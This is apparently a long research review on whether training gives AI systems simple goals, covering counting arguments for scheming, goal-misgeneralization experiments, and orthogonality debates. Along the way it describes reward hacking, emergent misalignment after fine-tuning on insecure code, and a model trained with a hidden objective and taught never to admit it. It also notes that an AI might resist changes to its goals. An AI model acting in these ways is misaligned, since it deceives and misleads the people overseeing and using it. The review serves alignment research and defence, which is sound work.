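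One objection is that compressing a system's features does not simplify a function of them. A commenter imagined a dim AI that has to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the numbers one to ten. Once it learns the concept of an even number, its goal has a much shorter description, but the same five numbers still satisfy that goal. Compression shortens the description of nearly everything, and it doesn't by itself change the system's goal.

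Ngo replied with the example of someone who wants to reach the edge of the earth and then learns that the earth is round. To keep exactly the same goal, this person would have to imagine a whole world in which the earth is flat and the photographs from space are fakes. Adopting a simple goal that fits the new picture, such as going into space or reaching a pole, would be far more natural. Many different old goals could become the same new one in this way. He thought the same happens more mildly with goals about air, once air turns out to be a mixture of gases with no sharp definition.

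The reply succeeds for goals that the new concepts break, where the system may well end up with the simplest translation, as the corridor agent might. It does little for goals that still make sense under the new concepts. People who learned that heat is moving particles, for example, could still want a warm bath. How much simplifying happens therefore depends on how often a system's discoveries break its goals, and both sides argued from examples.

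Another commenter pointed out that a cleverer mind also represents things that a simpler one doesn't. A mathematician may grasp calculus more compactly than a student, but also knows much more mathematics and wants to prove theorems whose statements the student could not follow. Dogs seem to have more complicated goals than single-celled animals, and people more complicated ones than dogs. New concepts make some new goals very short to describe, but also make new long ones possible.

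Ngo had raised several difficulties himself. A mind that stored only the laws of physics would take far too long to work out any chemistry, so intelligent systems keep the facts along with the laws. He therefore claimed only that their knowledge becomes more systematic, as when park rangers learn about evolution and can then see why the animals behave as they do, without forgetting what they already knew. He still expected goals to become more systematic too, partly because an agent with many conflicting aims needs some principle to settle the conflicts. But he also noted that an AI would not want its goals to change, since it would then achieve less of what it currently wants, and that it might accept being a little less intelligent to prevent this. He thought this counted against squiggles in particular, and much less against misaligned goals in general.

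Yudkowsky, commenting on the argument, attached little importance to the simplicity of the goals. He thought small squiggles were more likely than chance would suggest, because a system that scores one point per copy can score the most by making each copy as small as possible while still having it count. But he said the later steps of his argument don't depend on this, since giant mechanical clocks or nickel squiggles the size of a solar system would be just as worthless to people. When Ngo pressed him for a number, he guessed that perhaps one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of their resources on tiny squiggles, but said this could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred.

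He also said he would not be shocked if an AI's goals turned out far more complicated than human ones. Training might instil preferences much faster than evolution and experience do in people, and some might survive the AI's own reflection. Or arbitrary details of how it first resolved its conflicts might become permanent. So Yudkowsky's main worry, that a superintelligence would want something worthless to people, does not depend on whether Ngo is right that training produces simple goals.

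### The dispute over counting arguments

Claims about simple goals often rest on counting arguments. The simplest counting argument for scheming is that a well-behaved model needs a fairly specific goal, while almost any long-term goal could motivate a schemer. There are therefore "more" schemers, so training will probably find one. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) objects that the same reasoning would wrongly imply that a network should never generalise, because there are far more ways to fit some training examples and fail on everything else than to fit them and succeed elsewhere.

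One example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of possible answer tables has about 430 million digits. The network trained on 992 problems. Almost every table that gets those 992 right is wrong nearly everywhere else, yet trained networks do well on new problems. Researchers have also made networks that fit their training set almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new examples, by rewarding them for failing on held-out data. These networks lie close to the ones that ordinary training finds.

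Belrose and Pope attribute the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability if nothing favours one over another. Its answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. Dividing them into "the event happens" and "the event doesn't happen", for example, gives every event a probability of one half. They make a similar complaint about simplicity. If "simple" means "has a short description in a language that gives short descriptions to likely things", then calling schemers simple only restates the claim that they are likely. They put the chance that scheming emerges by itself at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

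Several critics, Hubinger among them, replied that the parody should count settings of the weights instead of functions, because training picks settings. A simple function has many more settings than a complicated one because it leaves more weights free to take any value. Each entry in a random table takes about 14 bits, so a random table agrees with all 992 training answers about once in 2 to the power of 14,000. If a procedure for addition takes fewer than 14,000 bits to specify, it has more settings than all the matching random tables combined, and counting settings predicts that the network will learn to add.

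Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, argued in his reply to Belrose and Pope that training data do not count against random goals if the system schemes. A system that understands its training and wants to survive it will give the right answers whatever its goal is. He called counting and simplicity two sides of the same coin, because a shorter specification leaves more goals possible. "The goal is helpfulness" is a longer specification than "the goal is". If the specification stops at "the goal is", whatever happens to be in the next slot becomes the goal.

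Byrnes agreed that the count of possible schemers is negligible evidence, but only if scheming is ruled out for other reasons, as he thought it was for the simple game-playing agents in published experiments. One of the critics' opponents added that once the count is over weights, "there are more schemers" becomes an empirical claim that nobody has shown. That seems right, since the repaired argument explains why networks generalise and still allows for schemers, but doesn't estimate how many there are.

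Belrose and Pope also question whether a network has a goal in any precise sense. They describe a hospital planner in which a language model proposes operations and a trained classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Given enough proposals, they expect the system to choose plans that fool the classifier, such as endlessly cleaning the operating theatre, rather than a plot to blackmail the management. On their view, the classifier's score is one influence on what the system does, and "goal" is a label people put on the resulting behaviour. The example is a reason for caution about any theory that equates a goal with one strong feature, but it relies on a classifier that scores the wording of plans, which is easy to fool. An agent that scored the outcomes its world model predicts, as Hibbard's does, would not choose a plan merely because it sounded safe.

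The argument resumed in May 2026 with *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, an essay built around Bertrand's paradox. The paradox concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The probability is a third if the chord joins two random points on the circle, a half if its midpoint is chosen at random along a radius, and a quarter if its midpoint is chosen at random from the whole disk. Each method chooses uniformly, but from a different set of possibilities. Similarly, the share of friendly goals depends on whether someone counts goals, programs or weights.

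A commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* accepted this and argued that friendly goals would be a tiny share under almost any way of counting not designed to include them. The essayist replied that hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution has repeatedly produced clever animals with legs. The essayist thought the important question was how hard it is to set up a process that selects for the property, which a count of the possibilities doesn't measure. By the end their views were close. The essayist accepted that counts are some evidence, which is more than Belrose and Pope accept, but weaker evidence the further they are from how systems are actually trained. The commenter agreed that nearly all the work is in finding out how training shifts the odds.

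### How many simple goals there are

Counting the simple goals can still show how much room the strong claim leaves. As an illustration that comes from none of these authors, suppose a network has 10,000 learned features, and a goal is simple if it maximizes or minimizes each of a few features, weighting them equally. For k features, there are C(10,000, k) ways to choose the features and 2ᵏ ways to choose which to maximize and which to minimize.

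| Features in the goal | Number of goals | As a power of two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | about 2¹⁴ |
| 3 | 1.3 trillion | about 2⁴⁰ |
| 10 | 2.8 × 10³⁶ | about 2¹²¹ |

Limiting a system to simple goals would be a severe restriction, because they are a tiny fraction of the sets of states that 10,000 features can distinguish. There would still be more ten-feature goals than anyone could ever list. Specifying one takes about 121 bits, or 121 parameters out of a trillion by Carlsmith's reckoning. A more capable system with more features would have more simple goals to choose from. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 features, for example, raises the number of three-feature goals from 1.3 billion to about 1.3 trillion.

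A mild preference for short goals is not enough to make training settle on the shortest. If each extra bit of length halves a goal's probability, a given ten-feature goal is 2¹⁰⁷ times less likely than a given one-feature goal. But there are 2¹⁰⁷ times as many ten-feature goals, so the two groups are about equally likely overall. The shortest goals are more likely overall only if training penalizes length more steeply than that.

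The count of possible goals depends on how the network's activity is divided into features, the kind of problem Bertrand's paradox illustrates. Many of the combinations counted would produce the same behaviour or describe nothing an agent could pursue. The count measures how many goals fit the description, but finding out which of them training would produce takes experiments.

How briefly a goal can be stated in terms of the network's features is also a poor guide to whether people would want it. If a care robot has one feature that closely tracks whether the grandmother is contented and another that tracks whether she is smiling, the goal of keeping her contented and the goal of keeping her face in a smile can each be specified with a single pointer to a feature.

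## Experiments on which goals training produces

As long as contentment and smiling go together, the care robot's trainers can't tell from its reward which one it aims at. Researchers deliberately create such ambiguities by training a system on cases where two goals earn the same reward, then testing it on cases where the goals call for different behaviour. If training favours simple functions of learned features, the system should end up with a goal that can be expressed briefly in terms of its own features, whether or not its designers intended that goal.

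### Rewards that fit more than one goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used simple video games to study which goals training produces. They use "goal misgeneralization" for cases where an agent earns little reward in a changed environment because, although it still acts skilfully, it seems to pursue a different goal. An agent that gets lost or stuck has instead lost capability. One of their four main examples was the coin game that Armstrong and colleagues later used to test concept extrapolation.

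| Game | What earned reward in training | Change in the test | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | Reaching a coin, always at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Ran to the end, usually past the coin |
| Maze with cheese | Reaching the cheese, always in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | Reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem 89 percent of the time |
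| Keys and chests | Opening chests, each of which uses up a key, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected every key before opening the last chest |

All four apparent goals can be stated briefly in terms of what the network sees. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour goals that use simpler features than the intended goal, or that give the agent a more frequent signal. They think collecting keys gave a more frequent signal. Some agents spent the rest of a game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only show how many keys the agent holds. This suggests their goal concerned how a key looks rather than what it is for.

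*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) attributes the apparent preference for colour over shape in the maze with a line to how agents detect colour. The researchers trained over 1,000 agents to reach a yellow line in a simplified maze. The agents receive each image as separate red, green and blue grids of numbers. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find the yellow line using either the red or the green grid. When the researchers gave 100 agents that differed only in their random seed a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, many went to the line and others to the gem. A green line is dim or invisible to an agent that relies on the red grid, so it goes to the gem. An agent that relies on the green grid sees both objects and presumably prefers the one with the familiar shape.

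A further test partly supported this account. An agent's choice between a green line and a red line explained just over half of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. There was also a rare exception: only one of 512 agents trained to reach a white line strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating skilfully. The agents' goals followed the network's features, as the argument from simplicity predicts, but those features did not match human concepts of colour or shape, and which one each agent used depended on chance.

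### When behaviour counts as a goal

These experiments infer goals from behaviour, and Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal test for doing so. It compares two explanations of the path τ that a system takes. On one, the system is an agent that pursues some reward R, which gives the path the probability

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

where η(R) is the prior probability of each reward. On the other, the system is a device that follows some fixed rule for moving. In a small grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old location was an agent. For a policy that had memorised one route and moved randomly elsewhere, the probability was about 0.07.

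The test considered only rewards for reaching one particular square. A policy with a long, irregular goal could therefore look like a device, and the method would miss the kind of goal that the strong claim rules out. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a sensible prior over goals is hard to choose and that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

A system may also have no single goal, because its parts can learn different ones. The coin agents consisted of an actor, which chose moves, and a critic, which estimated the value of each situation and trained the actor. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran through it in all 114 cases in which it got that far, so it had learned to keep moving right rather than to reach the wall.

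Language models can fail in the same way. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, trained models on multiple-choice mathematics questions whose correct answer was always option A, so always choosing A earned the same reward as solving the problems. Afterwards, a model with 1.5 billion parameters chose A on about 99 percent of new questions with shuffled answers. It got 26 percent right, compared with 67 percent for a copy trained on shuffled answers. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters fell from 82 to 31 percent. Larger models in the Qwen family mostly kept solving the problems.

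The models could still do at least some of the mathematics. In one with 3 billion parameters, another language model judged that about two thirds of the responses reasoned their way to the right answer and then selected a wrong option. The share was 19 percent under a stricter check that looked for the correct number in the reasoning. The behavior also spread to other subjects. When Mishra and colleagues offered the most susceptible model a harmful option and an honest one, the model chose the harmful option in 84 percent of samples when it was option A and never when it was option B.

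"Choose A" is about as simple as a function of features can be, but it is probably not a goal. The model does not plan to bring anything about, and a device that always presses the same button would do equally well. The result is better evidence about which habits training produces than about which goals a planning system would have.

### Moving the target inside a maze network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for a goal inside a network. The team included Alex Turner, who proposed the diamond training story. They studied one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which had trained with the cheese always in the top right five-by-five squares. In new mazes, it sometimes went to the corner and sometimes to the cheese. Three distances, including the straight-line distance to the cheese, predicted its choice 82.4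 percent of the time, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing "cheese". The agent was more likely to go to cheese that was closer in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for route length, which fits Turner's picture of shards that particular situations activate.

About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that roughly maps the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels whose activity marked the position of the cheese. They then replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze and looked at the agent's most likely move at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. This move changed in 40 percent of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 percent if it was in the same place.

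Raising a single number in one channel, out of 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network, could also redirect the agent. It then often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average probability per step that the agent would follow the direct route to a chosen square was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11. Moving the actual cheese worked better, so other parts of the network must also track it. Squares far from the route to the top right corner were hard to target.

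This is good evidence that a trained goal can consist partly of a pointer to a learned feature, as Carlsmith assumed in his estimate, and that people can redirect that pointer with little effort. But all the new targets were places, which the channels already represented. This kind of edit could not send the agent to the longest corridor, for example, unless a channel marked it.

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports something similar for language models doing multi-step programming tasks. Certain components, which the paper calls goal heads, encode the next sub-goal before the model writes the code for it. Copying this encoding can make the model carry out the same sub-goal in a different programming language, so the encoding seems to capture what the code should do rather than its exact wording. The task supplies these short-term goals, so the paper is weaker evidence about the goals that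 training produces.

### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

The experiments that bear most directly on misaligned goals involve fine-tuning, which is brief further training of a finished model on a small dataset. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure programs. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) describes their control experiment, which presented the same code as material for a security course. Most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared, so it depended more on the apparent intention behind the code than on the code itself. Nadaf also notes that the rate of misaligned answers in the original experiment was 20 percent on eight selected questions but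 6 percent on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that training on bad advice also causes broad misalignment. They wrote good and bad answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of bad answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and none of the sets of good answers did. Asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

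Reinforcement learning also produced broad misalignment in a reasoning model, o3-mini, when a grader rewarded wrong answers. A grade carries much less information than a full written answer, and none of the grades described a misaligned character. Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it. Some of the trained models referred to themselves in their written reasoning as characters such as a "bad boy persona".

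### Features for bad characters

To look for that representation, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into features, on text like GPT-4o's pre-training data. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on bad answers. They then raised each feature's activity in the original model and lowered it in the misaligned models. Ten features had the strongest effects in both directions. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona", responds mostly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm and satire.

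Their explanation is that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text. Playing a character who gives bad advice makes the bad answers in the new dataset more likely, so fine-tuning strengthens that character, including its other traits. The training data contain only faulty code or faulty advice, but on this account the easiest way to fit them is to strengthen an existing feature.

However, one feature does not explain all the misaligned behaviour. Raising the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while raising a satire feature did produce errors. Each misaligned model had its own mixture of bad behaviours, and none matched the effect of any single feature. This is closer to a combination of a few features than to a goal of maximising one.

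Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the approach on four open-weight models. Fine-tuning strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm and weakened features related to safety and being an assistant. Steering single features caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time, and steering the other way brought misaligned models almost back to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text linked to the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

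Nadaf tested whether fine-tuning on bad data needs a representation the model already has in order to produce misaligned answers. He gave a language model with 14 billion parameters the same text twice, once after describing the speaker as reckless and once after describing the speaker as careful. From the difference in the model's internal activity, he found a small set of directions that represent the kind of person speaking. Similar directions appeared in four unrelated subjects before any fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning on bad data reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the model without fine-tuning produced misaligned answers in up to 45.4 percent of cases.

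The removal also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the data were meant to teach. The model still wrote coherently, but it did not learn the behaviour another way. This is some of the best evidence that a trained disposition can depend on a concept the system already has, but it comes from one model. It is also unclear whether the directions came from pretraining or from the model's later training as an assistant.

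All these fine-tuning runs were short, and many adjusted only a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA. A short run after pretraining on a huge amount of text has little chance to build new features, so it makes sense that it strengthens old ones. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, was trained with reward over millions of games, which gave it time to build concepts. Wang and colleagues say their method works partly because a short run leaves most of the model's representations unchanged, and they recommend other tools for longer training.

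### Narrow behaviour without the broad character

A model trained on insecure code could learn just to write insecure code. This narrow solution may take longer to describe in the model's features than the broad one, general malice, because it combines "act badly" with a condition about the subject, even though it seems simpler to people. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that the broad solution is easier for a model to learn and more stable than the narrow one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrow solution by varying the learning schedule on one dataset. They found no strong run that fitted the training data as well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. This agrees with the 2025 result, but such a search cannot show that no narrow solution exists.

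Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found narrow behaviour after ordinary fine-tuning. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 models with public weights on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o again became broadly misaligned, but only two of the other 12 models did so in both of their training runs, and each of those two had more than 200 billion parameters. Three more did so in one of two runs.

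Schreiber and Goldstein also saved these models at intervals during training. In the seven runs that ended in broad misalignment, the models had on average learned 93 percent of the coding task before the misalignment became statistically detectable. Models stopped at that point wrote insecure code but otherwise seemed normal. The narrow behaviour came first, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the broad solution is always easier to learn. Further training then led the models to the broad solution, which fits better with the view that it is more stable.

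The early models may not have been as narrow as they looked. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5 percent of the training data were bad, though their tests still found no misaligned answers. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a model trained on a mixture with 10 percent insecure code. It gave no misaligned answers on the standard test, but it gave some when the prompt contained a cue that resembled the coding data. With the cue, the misbehaviour was as broad as in the original experiment, so training had evidently made it conditional without making it narrower.

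A second round of training can also separate the narrow habit of writing insecure code from broader misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on good health advice. After 35 small steps, only 0.5 percent of its answers were misaligned. It was still more likely to write insecure code than a model they had repaired with secure code, so part of the narrow habit had outlasted the broader misalignment. But such quick repairs can be misleading, according to *An Emergent Mirage* (2026). In that paper's experiments, a few good examples seemed to erase misalignment almost at once, mainly because the good and bad examples differed in length.

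*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight models with public weights and finds almost no shift in one, Qwen3.8-27B. The paper suggests that LoRA may have less effect on that model. Nadaf's own fine-tuning on code did not reproduce the original contrast, since insecure code presented as teaching material led to at least as many misaligned answers as plain insecure code. Existing features seem to strongly influence where training leads, but the size of the effect varies with the model, the data and the length of training.

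### Teaching a concept so that a goal can use it

In all these cases, the model already had the concept. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic created a different case in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), where they gave a model a secret goal for other researchers to practise finding. The goal concerned reward models, which are networks that predict how highly people will rate an answer and supply the reward in much of the training of commercial systems. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), which uses a 70-billion-parameter version of the model as a test case, the goal was to exploit fictional biases in reward models. The model could not have learned about these biases from ordinary text.

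Marks and colleagues therefore first taught the model about the biases with synthetic documents, which another model writes to state chosen facts. They then trained it to exploit some of the biases, and it also exploited others that appeared only in the documents.

Suppose the documents claim that reward models favor rhyming weather reports and recipes that mention salt twice. These preferences are unrelated, so a model that learned them as separate habits would not be expected to generalize from one to the other. Once the model has the concept "things reward models favor", a goal that refers to that concept covers both. Describing this goal in the model's old concepts would take a long, arbitrary list, but the new concept makes the description short. Training still followed a learned feature, but people had chosen that feature and installed it.

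The experiment shows that a system's concepts at one moment set no fixed limit on its later goals. It does not show that training can install a goal whose parts the model lacks, because the new concept consisted of familiar parts, such as answers, ratings and preferences. It also suggests that inferring goals from behaviour can be unreliable. According to *Split Personality Training*, Anthropic trained the model never to admit what it was doing, and outsiders could not recognise the fictional biases in its answers. Standard methods detected none of the exploitation.

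Later work has made the recipe more routine. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes AuditBench, a collection of models with unusual quirks, and trains models on the synthetic documents for four of its 16 quirks. One of the documents is an invented company's reply to a customer who disputed an invoice for a language model's writing services. But documents alone do not always change how a model behaves. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a failed attempt to use them to stop reward hacking from spreading into broader misalignment. In reward hacking, a model earns reward by cheating on its tasks. On all ten measures, models prepared with documents were more misaligned than models that received instructions in the prompt.

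### Arbitrary rules

The strongest challenge to the claim that trained goals are simple would be a system that learned an arbitrary goal matching none of its features and pursued it in new situations. The closest experiment tests facts rather than goals. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) took relations that language models already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with a random word. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They trained a model on the statement that the emblem of Paris in an imaginary novel is a crab, along with similar statements about other places, but never told it the rule. They then asked about places left out of this training, such as Munich.

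All 11 models learned every training example across 70 relations, but they extended the rule better when a linear probe could more easily read the original relation before training. Within each model, the correlation across relations was 0.87 to 0.92. It stayed between 0.70 and 0.82 after Mehri and Schütze controlled for how accurately the model could recall the original facts, how common the subjects were in text, and the numbers of subjects and answers. A model could therefore know a relation well and still fail to extend a rule based on it. The models' mistakes also tended to match the probe's. If a model gave Munich the zebra, which was the answer for Asian cities, a probe on the original model was also likely to have placed Munich in Asia.

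These results show that a model with enough capacity can memorize an arbitrary list in training, even if the list doesn't follow any feature. In cases the list doesn't cover, the model tends to generalize according to its readable features. If goals work this way, a system rewarded for owning certain stones might learn exactly which stones in its training set to collect, even if a strange rule had picked them out, but it would judge a new stone by colour or size.

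Mehri and Schütze's models learned to answer questions and did not have to plan, so extending the results from facts to goals is a guess. The random words in the experiments also always followed a relation that the models already knew. A stricter test would reward an agent according to a grue-like rule that matches no feature it has already learned, then observe what it pursues in situations that training did not cover.

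The researchers would also have to show that no feature for the rule existed beforehand, and current tools are poor at this. Mini and colleagues knew they had missed some of the parts that track cheese because moving the cheese worked better than their edits. A sparse autoencoder finds only the features that its training favours, and linear probes may have missed some of AlphaZero's concepts too.

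## What this means for the orthogonality thesis and for arbitrary misaligned goals

In most of the experiments, systems ended up pursuing goals that followed distinctions they could already compute. The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, so findings about a few trained networks can't refute its weak form, that for any tractable goal, some possible agent optimizes it. The findings matter more for the strong form, that such an agent need not be twisted or inefficient, and for predictions about the AIs people will build.

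### Whether an agent could exist for every goal

Armstrong defends the weak form in *General purpose intelligence* by listing what anyone who denies it has to believe. There would have to be some goal G that no efficient algorithm could pursue. A being with unlimited time and intelligence that wanted G would try to design such an algorithm and fail, and so would a human society with a million years, huge resources and a strong motive. A rich society that set out to achieve G directly would also fail, which Armstrong thinks contradicts everything we know about human nature.

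A society with a million years can learn new concepts, so this argument does not depend on the concepts it starts with. Armstrong's other argument, from ideal agents, is narrower. In a 2012 draft of *General purpose intelligence*, he claimed that AIXI works for any utility function, and a commenter pointed out that AIXI maximizes only functions of its own sensory data. In the published version, he says that any "measurable" goal can be paired with a reward signal, and in a footnote he sets aside the problem of how symbols come to refer to things, which is the main difficulty of the diamond maximizer.

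Armstrong also argues from Oracles, superintelligent AIs that accurately answer questions about the world. A human-level AI with goal G could ask an Oracle what each of its options would lead to, then choose the best one by its own standard. Together they would act as a superintelligence with goal G, so if no such superintelligence were possible, Oracles would be impossible too. The AI with the goal wouldn't need to detect what it wants. The fruit robot, for example, could ask which apple is sweetest. But it would need a way to refer to sweetness, and, as in the SmartVault problem, the Oracle would have to report actual sweetness rather than what a person would believe about it.

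Arbital relies more on the story of aliens who pay for paperclips. Its precise claim is that an agent that wants something for its own sake can achieve it at least as well as you, or a superintelligent version of you, could for payment. This still holds for a goal the agent cannot represent, but it shows very little. A fruit robot would choose by colour whether it was paid for sweet fruit or simply wanted it, and it would not do well in either case.

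Payment might help an agent learn the concept, though. Suppose the aliens pay for "glorps" and never explain the word. People could offer them objects, see which ones earn money, and work out what a glorp is, much as AlphaZero learned king safety from the results of games. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, suggests imagining that the payment comes in the far future, perhaps in another universe, because this is closer to wanting something for its own sake. In that version, nobody learns from the payments which objects were glorps, so people can pursue the goal only if they already understand it or can learn about it in some other way, such as from a definition or labelled examples.

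Bostrom's version of the orthogonality thesis allows for minds too simple to have some goals, and Armstrong's covers only highly intelligent agents. A comment on *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* claims that the thesis is dead because some goals don't fit into overly simple world models. That refutes a version in which every mind can have every goal, but not these two. The exceptions are mostly minds too simple to learn the concepts a goal requires, and few people worry about what those minds might do.

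### The obliqueness thesis

In 2024 Taylor proposed the "obliqueness thesis", which rejects both strong orthogonality and the opposite view that final goals converge as intelligence increases. She thinks greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without leading every agent to the same ones. In her view, an agent doesn't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with thought and values that stay fixed.

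Taylor argues that because goals are stated in an ontology, and more intelligent agents adopt more realistic ontologies, goals tend to change along with intelligence. Old values would carry over exactly if a new ontology only added detail to the old one, but Taylor says that physics has not developed this way. She compares the change to finding that a house has more rooms than you thought, connected differently, so that the old floor plan fits only if you distort it. She finds the known methods for translating goals between ontologies, including de Blanc's, unsatisfactory.

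She concludes that some goals suit some levels of intelligence better than others. Paperclips seem most relevant around the human level and become less natural as a category above it. A commenter on Arbital's entry asked whether a paperclip maximizer would stretch the definition of a paperclip once it learned that static electricity can hold papers together. The answer a designer would want depends on whether they cared about bent wire or about keeping papers together.

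This argument is strong for goals that stop making sense when a system learns new concepts, but many goals still make sense afterward. In a later debate, one participant observed that physics students don't usually change their tastes in art after a course on quantum mechanics. Another replied that losing belief in God can change a person's goals a great deal. Both are right about people, but a superintelligence's ontology might change much more than a person's does. Unnatural categories such as grue can still be usable. A superintelligence could predict which objects people would call paperclips, even if it had no other use for the category.

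Taylor's next point concerns the length of the program needed to describe an agent. She reads the strong form as implying that

length(agent) ≈ length(intelligence) + length(goal) + constant

A goal that reuses parts of the mind takes less space because, as Carlsmith noted, a mind that already has a concept only has to refer to it. For example, a mind that works by finding analogies between abstract algebraic structures and the world can state a goal about such structures in little space.

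This is a good objection to the idea that intelligence and goals are statistically independent, since any preference for short designs would favour some pairings of mind and goal over others. It is a weaker objection to Arbital's strong form, which says only that a goal brings no *extra* difficulty. A designer can always write the goal out separately and attach it, so the sum in the formula is roughly an upper limit. Reuse makes some goals shorter to describe than the formula predicts, but none longer.

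Taylor also argues that behaviour does not determine where beliefs end and values begin. Let P(w) be an agent's probability for world w, let U be its utility, and let e(w) be 1 if the world has some feature, such as rain, and 0 otherwise. Define a second agent by

P′(w) = P(w)(1 + e(w)) / Z and U′ = U / (1 + e(w))

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The expected utility of any action is then the same as before, divided by Z, so both agents always choose the same actions. The second agent doubles the weight of rainy worlds and cares half as much about what happens in them. Since nobody thinks that beliefs are independent of intelligence, Taylor doubts that values are. She considers this one of her weaker arguments. A chess program that searches with a separate scoring function does keep its goal apart from its predictions, even though an observer could divide up its behaviour differently.

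Taylor's model of a thinker with limited computing power is logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. It can settle on almost any probability for a statement that nobody can prove or disprove, so its beliefs don't all converge. But they keep changing to become more consistent with each other, and she sees no part of the system that stays fixed like a goal. If someone added a symbol for utility, the system would revise its judgements about that symbol too.

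The usual reply to arguments like Taylor's is that the thesis concerns which agents are possible, not which are likely. One defender framed the strong form around a designer who understands intelligence deeply and has no competitors. Under the strong form, the extra difficulty this designer faces in building in a goal is proportional to the goal's complexity. The strong form doesn't imply that every goal is equally likely to emerge from training or competition, a claim he called "trivially false". He also had doubts about some goals, such as covering the universe in paperclips while believing that 4 is prime.

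Taylor answers that forecasts must account for likelihood, so the correlations matter more than mere possibility. Readers seem to confuse the two. In one small informal poll, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to imply little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In a reworded version, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility. Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are "3 degrees off" from full convergence, but says it is unclear what question this answers. One commenter told her that aligning AI would be as important as ever if superintelligences could still end up with different values. She replied that people would have less influence over the result than they hope.

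### What flexibility costs

The strong form also says that pursuing an arbitrary goal need not make an agent inefficient, and Beren Millidge questions this in *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023). An agent that used explicit search at every step could easily take on a new goal, but it would need a prohibitive amount of computation. If it had ten possible actions and tried every sequence of ten, it would have to predict the outcomes of ten billion sequences before it moved, whereas a learned policy needs one pass through a network. Engineers therefore do the planning in advance, during training, but a policy trained for one reward may be very bad for another.

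Millidge treats full orthogonality as one end of a trade-off between generality and efficiency. The steepness of that trade-off could determine whether the future contains one fully general system, several general ones or many specialists. MuZero supports his account, since its learned model was accurate mainly for its own usual behavior. But the trade-off concerns the ability to change goals. A system trained from the start to make paperclips could be as efficient as one trained to cure diseases, so Millidge's argument gives no reason to expect that a misaligned goal acquired during training would make a system less capable. Language models also switch easily between many tasks, at least when people can describe the tasks in familiar words.

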